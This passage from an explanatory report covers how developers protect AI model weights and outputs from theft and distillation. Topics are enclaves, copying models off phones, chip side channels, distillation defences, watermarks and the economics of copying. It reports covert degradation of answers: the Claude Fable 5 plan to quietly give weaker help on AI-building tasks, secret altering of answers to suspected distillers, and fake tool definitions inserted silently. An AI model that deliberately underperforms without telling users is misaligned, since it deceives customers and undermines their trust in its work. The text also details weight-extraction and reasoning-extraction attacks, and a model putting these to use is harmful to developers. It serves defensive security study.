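Brown and colleagues tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but the difficulty rose by only 3 to 10%. Different weights can produce identical outputs, so a developer can also defend a model by regularly changing its weights to an equivalent set, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. A thief can partly undo this by converting every piece to a standard form. The researchers recovered a usable layer this way with little computing, but recovering a whole model proved much harder.

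### Encryption and hardware enclaves

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent between machines, because an intruder who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the key. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for companies that deploy AI, recommends encrypting weights in both cases.

Encryption normally stops protecting the weights when the model starts running, because the server decrypts them and loads them into memory for the processor to use. If the model is in constant use, the decrypted weights stay in memory for as long as the server is running. An intruder who controls the server can copy them from there without accessing the encrypted file, which is the situation Brown and colleagues assume.

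A hardware enclave closes most of this gap. It is a part of the processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read, including the operating system and the people who administer it. Using one to protect data during computation is called confidential computing, and it works as follows:

1. The server loads the software that will run the model into the enclave.
2. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
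3. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the developer has approved.
4. If they match, the key server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. Only the answers leave it in readable form.

If an intruder changes the software to copy out the weights, its fingerprint also changes, so it never receives the decryption key. The weights are readable only inside the enclave. A large model runs on many chips at once, so the connections between the chips also need encryption.

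The approved software can still contain a flaw that lets an attacker read the weights from inside. RAND also lists attacks by someone with physical access, who may be able to break into the chip or learn about its contents from its power use and emissions. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next major step in protecting weights, but in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for routine use with large models. RAND requires confidential computing only from level 4 up, along with limits on outgoing data and at least four independent layers of security.

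## Models copied from phones and other devices

Guarded servers and limits on outgoing data protect a model only while it stays in the developer's data centre, but developers install many models on phones, cameras, cars and customers' own servers.

### Why developers hand over the file

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on phones, names privacy, speed and offline use as the main benefits of running a model on the device. A phone that analyses a photograph itself doesn't have to upload it or wait for a server's reply, and it works without a signal. The developer also saves money, since the model runs on the customer's processor.

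When a model runs on a user's device, the user receives the model and everything needed to run it. The owner of a phone can unpack its apps, install tools that read its memory, or open the case and take measurements from the chip.

### A search of 46,753 apps

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues carried out the first large study of how well apps protect their models. They downloaded 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their software unpacked each app, searched its code for the names of common machine-learning tools, and picked out likely model files by name, location and size.

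To identify encrypted models, the researchers measured each file's entropy, a measure from 0 to 8 of how unpredictable its bytes are. Encrypted data looks random and scores almost 8, while ordinary model files mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5. They treated a file as encrypted if it scored about 7.99 or more and was not simply compressed.

"Mind Your Weight(s)" found on-device models in 1,468 apps, 602 of which (41%) left them unprotected. Anyone could copy these models by downloading and unpacking the app. Only 26% of the Google Play apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% on Tencent's store and 66% on 360's store. Many Chinese apps used models from specialist suppliers such as SenseTime, whose software comes with encryption. Of the 6,522 model files, 4,254 were unprotected. That is 65%, although the paper gives 77%.

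Encryption often failed too, because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. The researchers installed apps on their own phones and used Frida, a common tool for inserting code into a running app. In most cases they copied the decrypted model from memory just before the app freed that memory.

The researchers tried this on 82 apps and got the model to run in 29. Many of the others were loan or banking apps that first required a local phone number or bank account. The researchers copied models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper gives 66%). They had chosen the Chinese apps partly for the popularity of their models, so this figure isn't an estimate for all encrypted apps. Suppliers sell the same model to many customers, so the copied models also appeared in other apps, 347 in all.

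Extra layers of encryption made little difference. One loan app encrypted each model and then encrypted the archive that held them, but the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory. They warned 12 companies, and five replied. One hadn't realised that its models could leak, and another was waiting for hardware that could protect them.

### Models in current phones and browsers

Researchers still find readable models, including some from the largest companies. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined models built into Apple's operating systems for tasks such as sorting text messages and predicting when to finish charging a battery. They collected 1,137 model files. More than half came from system software that Apple distributes publicly, so a copier could get those without an iPhone.

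The weights were readable in 368 of the files. The others weren't necessarily encrypted, because the scan couldn't interpret some formats that the researchers then read with other software. The total also counts a model more than once when Apple ships it on several kinds of device.

Having the weights doesn't always give a copier a working product. Apple's message filter for American English works only on text that other software has already converted into numbers. The researchers couldn't find that software, so they had to test the filter with a substitute.

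*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) describes an unencrypted model found in the files of SafetyCore, a Google service for Android that detects nudity in pictures. A four-letter marker near the start of the file identified the model.

Google's Chrome browser also downloads a small language model, Gemini Nano, to desktop computers by default, in a file called "weights.bin" (Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026)). An Engadget reporter found the file, which was more than 4 gigabytes, in a normally hidden folder on a Mac (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*). Somebody has posted what they say is an earlier version on Hugging Face, under the title *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, with instructions for running it in a web page. The Hugging Face post offers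 no proof of where the file came from.

Copying models from real apps is less reliable when the model file is protected. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes an earlier study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Advanced methods that read memory or measured the hardware worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. When a copier can reach a model, reusing it is partly automatic. The review reports that a tool called DeMistify generated working scripts to reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

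### Measuring the chip

A copier who can't read a device's memory may still be able to learn about the model from the chip's electromagnetic signal. This signal is called a side channel because it reveals information that the chip was never meant to output.

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights this way from two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers that run neural networks inside other products. They removed the heat sink, placed a probe beside the power-supply components, and recorded the signal with a high-speed oscilloscope while the network processed known inputs.

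The attack works because the chip calculates a weighted sum in steps, multiplying each input by a weight and adding the result to a running total. If the copier already knows the earlier weights, each new total depends on only one or a few unknown weights. For each possible value of those weights, the copier predicts the total and compares the prediction with the signal, which tends to vary with the number of ones in the total's binary form.

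For example, suppose the running total starts at zero, the unknown weight is either 5 or 6, and the copier submits inputs of 3 and 5.

| Possible weight | Total for input 3 | Ones | Total for input 5 | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 25 (binary 11001) | 3 |
| 6 | 18 (binary 10010) | 2 | 30 (binary 11110) | 4 |

The weight is 5 if input 3 produces the stronger signal and 6 if input 5 does. Real measurements are so noisy that the researchers needed up to 20 million recordings on one of the boards.

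The attack assumes that the copier knows the network's architecture. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, showed how to recover the architecture from the electromagnetic signal of Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running models in small devices. They worked through the network one layer at a time, running the 5,530 possible configurations for each layer on the same kind of chip and choosing the one whose signal best matched the recording.

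| Device | What the researchers recovered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Google Edge TPU | The architecture but no weights | About 3 hours per layer |
| Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters from two layers | 10 days of recording, then 6 minutes per weight |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters from one layer | 1 day of recording, then 5 minutes per weight |

Across 18 networks, the Edge TPU attack was 99.91% accurate on average. In one network, the only error was a count of 963 units in a layer that had 965. But Kurian and colleagues assumed that the copier could run other models on the device and would correctly guess how the layers connect where a network branches. They also used a motorised probe station to find the best spot on the chip.

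Nobody has shown that the two attacks work together on one device. The network on the Jetson boards has millions of parameters, and at six minutes each, recovering one million of them in sequence would take more than 11 years. Many computers can share this work, and Horvath and colleagues thought a well-funded company or state could extract the whole network, although they couldn't do so themselves. In later layers on the Orin Nano, each running total depends on four unknown weights, which raises the number of possibilities from 256 to about 4.3 billion.

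These attacks also require keeping the device in a laboratory, often for days. Reading the model from memory is far quicker where it works, so these attacks are a last resort for a copier. Huang and colleagues likewise conclude that many attacks on phone models depend on strong assumptions about the target.

### Encrypting or splitting the model

Encrypting the model file adds little delay. In tests for *TZ-LLM* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues decrypted an 8-gigabyte language model in 0.9 seconds. Encryption stops people who only unpack the app, but not someone with full control of the phone, because the phone has to obtain the key to decrypt the file. Guyomard and colleagues point out that most software for running models is open source, which makes it relatively easy to find the step that loads the decrypted file.

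A developer can instead keep some of the model's layers on a server, so that the file on the device is incomplete. The device then needs a connection for every answer, and the values it sends may reveal something about the user's data. Exchanges with the server also add delay, especially for a language model, which has to use all its layers for every token. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, a reply of 200 tokens would take 10 seconds longer.

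Even when a model is split between a phone and a server, someone who controls the phone can record what it sends to the server and what comes back, then train replacements for the server's layers on those pairs. Keeping more layers on the server makes this harder, but the developer then saves less by using the customer's processor.

In 2025, Apple used an on-device language model with about three billion parameters for basic tasks and ran larger models on its servers, according to *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025). This keeps the larger models' weights off the phone but doesn't protect the smaller model's.

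### Why phone enclaves struggle

Many phones have a hardware enclave, usually based on Arm TrustZone, designed for small programs such as those that handle passwords. Wang and colleagues explain why a language model is a poor fit for it.

One problem is memory. Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, takes up about 8 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and phones have at most 24 gigabytes for everything. If the enclave reserves enough memory permanently, other apps run short. If it reserves it only when needed, the phone first has to clear a few large unbroken blocks, which can take 4.2 seconds. Clearing the memory, starting the software, and reading and decrypting the file delayed the model's first word by a total of 11.6 seconds.

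The enclave also normally can't use the phone's AI accelerator, because ordinary apps need it. On the main processor alone, Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt. The accelerator was 12.5 times as fast, which would cut this to about 13 seconds.

Some designs therefore run only the sensitive layers in the enclave and send the rest to the accelerator, often with the weights scrambled. Moving data back and forth and unscrambling the results take time. Most scrambling methods also don't work with the low-precision weights that phones use to save memory, and a copier can defeat some of these methods using publicly available models. The TEESlice design resists this attack, but it requires the developer to modify the model and leaves some weights outside the enclave.

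Wang and colleagues kept the entire model inside the enclave. Their system loads the weights in the order the model uses them, so it can start computing before they have all loaded. It also lets the enclave temporarily use the accelerator through a small piece of control software. The first word took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average, depending on the model and test, than when the same models ran outside the enclave, also with gradual loading. The rest of the text came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

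That overhead is modest, but the researchers call their tests preliminary and ran them on a development board instead of a phone. Their design also doesn't address side-channel attacks or physical attacks on the memory, which TrustZone doesn't encrypt.

### What the developer loses

Most models copied from devices are small. The largest that Sun and colleagues list took up 20 megabytes. Chrome's file is much bigger, but Kimi K3, which anyone can download, is nearly 400 times as large as Chrome's. A competitor won't find a leading language model on a phone, because phones have too little memory. Even if a phone with 24 gigabytes of memory used all of it for a model at four bits per weight, it could hold only 48 billion parameters, and K3 has 2.8 trillion.

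The models are also cheaper to replace. Sun and colleagues estimated that developing one might cost $772,040, nearly all of it to pay five engineers for a year. That is about 1% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4.

The loss is more serious for a company whose main product is the model on the device. Face++, a Chinese supplier of face recognition, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline. Such a licence doesn't limit the number of devices, so the supplier can't easily tell when somebody else is using its model. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps shared a licence, including one licence used by 12 companies. They suspected that many of these uses were illegal. Models can also be leaked from customers' servers, which can hold much larger models than phones can. For example, an employee of one of Mistral's customers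 leaked Miqu.

Copying these models can also harm people other than their developers. Of the apps with on-device models in the 2020 study, 872 checked that a live person was in front of the camera, and many banking and loan apps used models to confirm a customer's identity. A criminal with a copy of such a model can practise fooling it without triggering any alarms. One of these models appeared in 81 apps, so a method that worked against one app might work against the others.

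## Spoiling a distilled copy and proving where a model came from

A developer that can't keep copiers away from its model can try to make the answers they collect less useful for training. It can also mark the model or its answers to recognise a copy later. Spoiling the answers hinders only distillation, but a mark can also help trace a leaked or stolen model file.

### Withholding the reasoning

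The simplest way to spoil an answer is to leave out its most useful part. OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an experiment that supports this policy. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from the exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

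Hiding the reasoning works only if copiers can't get the model to reveal it. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. A filter now checks whether the model is leaking reasoning into the commands it sends to other software. O’Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

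### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to show a model's reasoning but make it bad training material. A language model usually has several acceptable choices for the next token, and the method shifts the choice towards tokens that would harm a student model trained on the output.

The developer doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. For each possible next token x, the teacher's new probability is proportional to

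p(x)^(1/τ) × exp(λ × Δ(x))

where p(x) is the teacher's original probability and τ is the temperature, the usual setting for how random the choice is. Δ(x) estimates how much training on x would increase the stand-in's errors on a chosen task, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the teacher chooses its tokens in the ordinary way.

Calculating Δ(x) directly would mean a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. The method avoids this by shifting the stand-in's weights slightly in the direction that increases its errors. In the simplest version,

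Δ(x) ≈ (log q′(x) − log q(x)) / ε

where q(x) and q′(x) are the stand-in's probabilities for x before and after the shift, and ε is the size of the shift. If a token becomes more likely as the stand-in gets worse, training on that token should also make the stand-in worse. Two runs of the stand-in therefore give a score for every token at once.

The table shows an invented example with τ = 1 and λ = 0.1.

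| Token | Teacher's probability | Δ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 46% |
| B | 29.99% | 10 | 54% |
| C | 0.01% | 10 | 0.02% |

Token B becomes more likely than A because it is both plausible and harmful. Token C is just as harmful but remains very unlikely because the teacher gives it a low probability. This is meant to keep the text acceptable to customers.

The defence doesn't fully succeed. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy came with a drop of about 40% in the student's. Few paying customers would accept a 20% loss in accuracy.

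### Rewriting the reasoning

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher answer normally and then had a second model rewrite its reasoning. The rewriter had to leave the final answer correct and keep the text coherent. In symbols, they wanted

Acc(S) − Acc(S′) > δ and Acc(T) − Acc(T′) ≤ ε

where Acc is accuracy, S is a student of the original reasoning and S′ a student of the rewritten version. T and T′ are the teacher before and after rewriting. The student's loss should exceed a large amount δ, and the teacher's should be no more than a small amount ε.

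The rewriter followed a written instruction, and another language model proposed candidates for it. The researchers scored each candidate by training stand-in students on the rewritten reasoning and measuring how much accuracy they lost. They gave the scores to that model, which then proposed new instructions. The best instruction reduced students' accuracy to below 20% on both GSM8K and a harder mathematics test, a fall of up to 61%. It also raised the teacher's accuracy by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on the harder test.

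The teacher improved because the rewriter, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, corrected some of the 7-billion-parameter teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct it, so it shouldn't expect the same improvement. It would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer. Accuracy measures only the final answer, and a customer who reads the reasoning to check that answer may find the rewritten reasoning less helpful.

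Ma and colleagues tried two ways around their own defence. Paraphrasing the reasoning before training made the student models even worse, and so did a training method that gives more weight to the important steps. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning afterwards might still repair some of the damage.

### What a persistent copier can recover

Most tests of these defences assume a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies the copier's query budget (how many requests they can make), data budget (how many different questions they have) and access to the API's features.

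Researchers tested antidistillation sampling with 5,231 questions and settings that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or more. The altered answers often contained repeated passages. Deleting these recovered much of the student's lost accuracy and took no extra queries. In the original evaluation, training on answers from the strongest settings left students worse than no training at all. After the deletions, training helped at every setting.

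The copier can do even better with more queries. When a question received a wrong answer, Libon and colleagues asked it again, up to two more times in each pass through the set. At the three weakest settings, making twice as many queries as there were questions almost completely restored the student's accuracy.

A copier may well have that many queries, because the defence also gives ordinary customers a reason to ask again. If the teacher gets 70% of its answers right and every attempt has the same chance of being right, a customer needs an average of about 1.4 attempts (1/0.7) per correct answer. A copier with 5,231 questions who retries at the same rate makes about 7,500 queries. When Libon and colleagues used measured retry rates to set such a budget, the extra queries almost completely cancelled the defence's effect at the stronger settings.

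Another weakness was prefilling, a feature that lets a customer write the beginning of the model's reply. Making every reply begin with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about five more percentage points. Anthropic removed prefilling starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek still offers it.

Libon and colleagues did not vary the number of different questions, so their results don't show how much a larger collection would help. Writing new questions that draw out useful reasoning is expensive, while repeating an old one costs a copier only the price of a query. The results also don't carry over directly to trace rewriting. Discarding wrong answers works against antidistillation sampling because those answers are part of the damage, but rewritten reasoning leads to the right answer, so this filter would not remove it.

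### Altering answers in secret

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the suggested changes include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The company wouldn't tell the account holder, since a distiller who knew could switch accounts. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the advice applies when a company is highly confident that a request is malicious.

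Secrecy may not last long against the largest distillers. The agencies say Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting countermeasures. A copier could send the same questions from an account with a long, ordinary history and compare the replies.

A wrongly suspected customer is less likely to run such a check. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other accounts would flag 900 distillers and 999 innocent customers. More than half of the altered answers could then go to innocent customers, depending on how much each account is used. Requiring more evidence before flagging an account would spare some of these customers but miss more distillers.

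Changing an answer's wording or substituting an equally good line of reasoning does those customers little harm, but shallower reasoning could put an error into a company's software or analysis. The customer would have no reason to complain or ask for a review. SecureWorld points out that publishing the advice also gives every heavy user reason to wonder whether they are receiving worse answers.

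The agencies say that companies should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes. A company has to know who these people are to do so, but their automated tests can look a lot like distillation, with thousands of similar prompts that probe how the model reasons.

Anthropic had already tried secretly altering answers for a related purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would quietly give less effective help with building advanced AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that customers could unknowingly receive a deliberately weakened answer, and former White House adviser Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage".

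Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the restriction visible. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether. According to an article on Wallstreetcn, people can more easily detect and avoid a visible restriction, so Anthropic had to make it broader, which would block more harmless requests.

Openly blocking distillers can also harm legitimate customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October defences can wrongly block a legitimate request, for which the customer is still charged. But a customer who gets no answer at least knows that something went wrong.

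Some hidden countermeasures are already in use. Libon and colleagues cite a March 2026 leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the API could silently add definitions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on recordings of those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

### Fingerprints in the weights

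If a suspect model's weights are public, anyone can compare them with the original's. Models trained from different random starting weights end up with different final weights, even if they learn the same tasks. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a simple comparison can expose a lightly altered copy.

But a copier can disguise the weights without changing the model's outputs. In a simple attention layer, the scores that relate one token to another depend on the product of two matrices, A and B. A copier can replace A with AG and B with G⁻¹B, for any invertible matrix G, and the product is still AB. A good fingerprint therefore relies on quantities that these changes don't affect, such as AB.

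*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing approaches. HuRef derives a signature from stable directions in the weights, while REEF compares the values that two models compute internally. Both require access to the inside of the suspect model, so neither works on a service that returns only text.

Weight fingerprints also can't identify the teacher of a distilled model. A fingerprint would link Stanford's Alpaca to LLaMA, its base model, but not to the OpenAI model whose outputs it was trained on.

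### Planted questions and inherited watermarks

A developer can make copies of a model recognisable from their answers alone by fine-tuning the original to give a specific, unusual reply to a secret question. If a suspect service gives the same reply, it is probably running a copy. Instructional Fingerprinting, a method from 2024, uses eight such questions and counts the expected reply to any one of them as proof.

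An odd question with a fixed reply stands out, so whoever runs the copy can easily disrupt these marks by rewording incoming questions or filtering the answers. Sun and colleagues instead trained models to structure their conclusions in particular ways when answering ordinary questions on one subject. In mathematics, the pattern might be a certain relation between a calculation and its result, and the wording and numbers can vary as long as that relation holds.

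To plant the mark, they had another model write answers with the chosen structures and kept only the answers that passed a software check for those structures. They then fine-tuned the model on equal parts of these answers and ordinary ones, so that the pattern would appear in the chosen subject but rarely elsewhere. The owner can later test a suspected copy with normal questions that don't look like a test.

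A mark meant to detect distillation has to pass from the teacher's answers into the student. Ma and colleagues adapted trace rewriting to do this. They chose a secret trigger and a target, and had the rewriter insert the statement "trigger = target" into 10% of the reasoning. A student that trains on this text learns the association, and the developer can test for it by asking about the trigger.

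The table compares their method with four others after 20 test questions. Each group of three percentages is for students based on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, in that order. The false-alarm columns give results for models that were not trained on marked text.

| Method | Teacher's accuracy | Mark found in students | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 89% | | |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 89% | 100, 100, 100% | 100, 100, 99% |
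| Hidden wave in the probabilities | 69% | 6, 4, 8% | 16, 13, 7% |
| Favouring a secret set of tokens | 71% | 0, 0, 88% | 0, 1, 0% |
| Inserting a message directly | 89% | 100, 52, 100% | 2, 0, 0% |
| Rewriting with a trigger | 91% | 100, 99, 100% | 2, 0, 0% |

Synonyms are useless as evidence here because the test flags nearly every model. Favouring certain tokens is a common way to mark AI-written text, but the pattern mostly failed to carry over to the student models. The rewriting method did best, but its false-alarm rates come from only three clean models, each tested on 100 random selections of questions. The rates show that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of questions. With so few models, however, they give little indication of how often the test would flag other clean models.

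### Calculating the risk of a false accusation

Sun and colleagues give a fuller account of this risk. They first tested models without the mark and concluded that a chance match should occur in at most 2.95% of answers. An unmarked model asked 100 questions should therefore produce about three matches. To keep the risk of a false accusation below one in 1,000, they set the threshold at

100 × 0.0295 + √(100/2 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5

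which they rounded up to 22. They accuse a model only if it produces more than 22 matches.

This formula is deliberately cautious. If the answers are independent and each has exactly a 2.95% chance of matching, the probability of ten or more matches is about 0.08% by direct calculation, which is below one in 1,000. The formula's larger threshold allows for some unusual models, but not all. An innocent model that happened to use the chosen structures in 20% of its answers would exceed 22 matches about a quarter of the time.

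The risk also grows with the number of suspects. A developer that tested 5,000 unrelated models, each with a one-in-1,000 risk, could expect up to five false accusations. Choosing the questions after seeing the suspect's answers would be worse, because anyone who searches through enough questions will find coincidences. A developer can show that it didn't do this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its secret questions and replies before releasing the model.

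### How well marks survive

Someone with a copied model can fine-tune it, store it at lower precision, remove some of its weights or merge it with another model. Sun and colleagues tested their mark on Qwen and Llama models after changes that included the first three, and with different settings for generating text. They could still detect the mark in all 57 combinations of model and condition, and they didn't falsely accuse any of the unmarked models they tried. The models tested were small, with up to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that the copier didn't know the secret structures or the test questions.

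Merging can also erase a mark by shrinking the weight changes that created it. The simplest merge averages the weights of two models with the same architecture. If planting a mark raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, averaging it with 0.50 from an unmarked relative leaves 0.54. That halves the change, and the model may no longer give the secret reply. *MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by simulating a merge while planting the mark and adjusting the weights until the reply survived it.

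The best marks also survive distillation. A student distilled from Sun and colleagues' marked model exceeded the threshold when only 5% of its training data came from the chosen subject. Ma and colleagues tried to remove their trigger by deleting the text around every equals sign, paraphrasing the reasoning, and using a training method designed to remove watermarks. Each attempt made the student less accurate, and they could still detect the mark.

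But Ma and colleagues assumed that the copier used a single teacher. If a company mixed answers from several models and then ran a long stage of reinforcement learning, the mark would be more likely to fade. A mark also has to be in place before the copying starts, so it can't be used to show whether someone copied an older, unmarked model.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Both models' weights were public, so the group could compare them directly. In its paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights (how widely they vary) in each of the four matrices in every attention layer. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives a curve for each type of matrix.

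The group reported an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models' curves, where 1 means the curves rise and fall exactly together. It took this as a sign of "upcycling", in which a developer duplicates parts of an existing model to make a larger one, then trains it further.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model. It said Pangu had important innovations of its own and was the first model of its kind built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code from other developers and said it had followed the licences.

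A reply posted on the group's GitHub page, in the name of Pangu's developers, also disputed the method. It said the same calculation gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models from different companies, including models from the Chinese company Baichuan and from Alibaba. If so, a high score partly results from similar architectures and training methods.

The objection is serious because the method reduces millions of weights to a single number per matrix. Two series that both rise will correlate strongly even if they have nothing to do with each other. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 20, 30, 45 have a correlation of 0.99. A correlation of 0.927 therefore means little unless we know how often independently trained models score as high.

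The correlation was a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that Huawei copied Qwen. A more convincing test would compare many pairs of independently trained models with pairs in which one model is known to derive from the other. It would also use individual weights or products such as AB, which contain far more information than a standard deviation. Huawei could also release copies of the model saved at intervals during training, starting from the random weights.

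### Why "I am Claude" is weak evidence

People often suspect distillation when one company's model introduces itself as another's. But unlike a secret trigger, "I am Claude" appears all over the internet, so a developer can accidentally include it in training data through published chat logs, other people's datasets, or web pages. DeepSeek says OpenAI models' answers got into V3's training data through web pages.

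Instructions can also change the name a model gives. According to the agencies, MiniMax inserted instructions to make Claude Code identify itself as a MiniMax product. A service might also say "I am Claude" because it forwards requests to Claude, as Anthropic says Moonshot did with customer requests. That answer would be evidence about the service but not about how Moonshot trained its own model.

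A model that gives the right name may still be a copy. With almost no effort, a copier can delete every mention of Claude from the training data or fine-tune the student to give a different name.

Similarly, even a carefully calibrated watermark can show that the teacher's text reached the student, but not how it got there. If customers publish marked answers online, another developer may collect them with the rest of the web and unknowingly train on them. To prove that a developer used fake accounts to get the text, an accuser needs evidence about the accounts themselves, such as the request metadata that Anthropic used to trace a campaign to MiniMax.

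## What cheap copying does to the return on building a model

Developers that ban accounts and plant watermarks are trying to protect what a finished model earns. Copying may also reduce investment in future models, because a company has less reason to pay to build a model it expects rivals to copy.

### The argument and an example

A developer pays the large cost of training a model before selling anything, while running the finished model costs comparatively little per answer. A copier who avoids most of the training cost can afford to charge only slightly more than the running cost. The original developer must then cut its prices or lose customers, and a developer that expects this invests less. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article that calls for sanctions, describes the result as a subsidy to the global AI market at American developers'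 expense.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that earns $100 million a month, after running costs, until a rival releases a copy, and $20 million a month after that. If the copy appears after 12 months, the developer recovers its $1 billion in 10 months. If the copy appears after three months, the developer has earned only $300 million by then and needs another 35 months to recover the remaining $700 million, for a total of 38 months.

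A model may be out of date by then. If it sells for T months and the copy arrives after L months, the developer's total profit in millions of dollars is

100 × L + 20 × (T − L) − 1,000

The table gives the results for a model that sells for 24 months.

| Lead over the copy | Months until the cost is repaid | Result after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | $440 million profit |
| 7 months | 22 | $40 million profit |
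| 3 months | 38 | $280 million loss |

The developer needs a lead of six and a half months to break even. With a three-month lead, it could still break even on a model that cost $720 million, so it might respond to the threat of copying by building a smaller model rather than no model at all.

Competitors also catch up by honest means, so the example overstates the profit lost to copying. Suppose a rival that copied nothing would have matched the model in month 9. The developer would then have made $200 million over the 24 months. With a copy in month 3, it loses $280 million instead, so copying costs the developer six months of higher profits, or $480 million.

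*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) examined 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. On average, an imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years. Companies in these industries kept developing new products, but their imitators had to pay most of the original cost. Someone who steals a model's weights pays almost none of it, and someone who distills a model pays an amount in between.

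### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's V3 is the usual example of a cheap model from a company accused of copying. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This covers only the official training run, and DeepSeek stated that it had left out earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The figure doesn't include salaries either.

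Just Security puts R1's cost at roughly $6 million, but DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only V3, R1's base model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the American research group Epoch AI, says many claims about R1's low cost are overstated. It also notes that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, which DeepSeek's figure leaves out.

DeepSeek's figure is fairly compared with the cost of other companies' final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 calculations and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. At DeepSeek's cost per calculation, o1 would have cost about $56 million. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, which are 14 and 36 times DeepSeek's figure. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes'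 *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is 1,600 times DeepSeek's figure, but it covers much more than one training run.

The NSA, CISA and FBI object to the $5.6 million figure for a different reason. They call it misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. That phrase could mean the price of the answers or the cost of building the models that generated them, and these amounts are very different.

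### What the answers would cost

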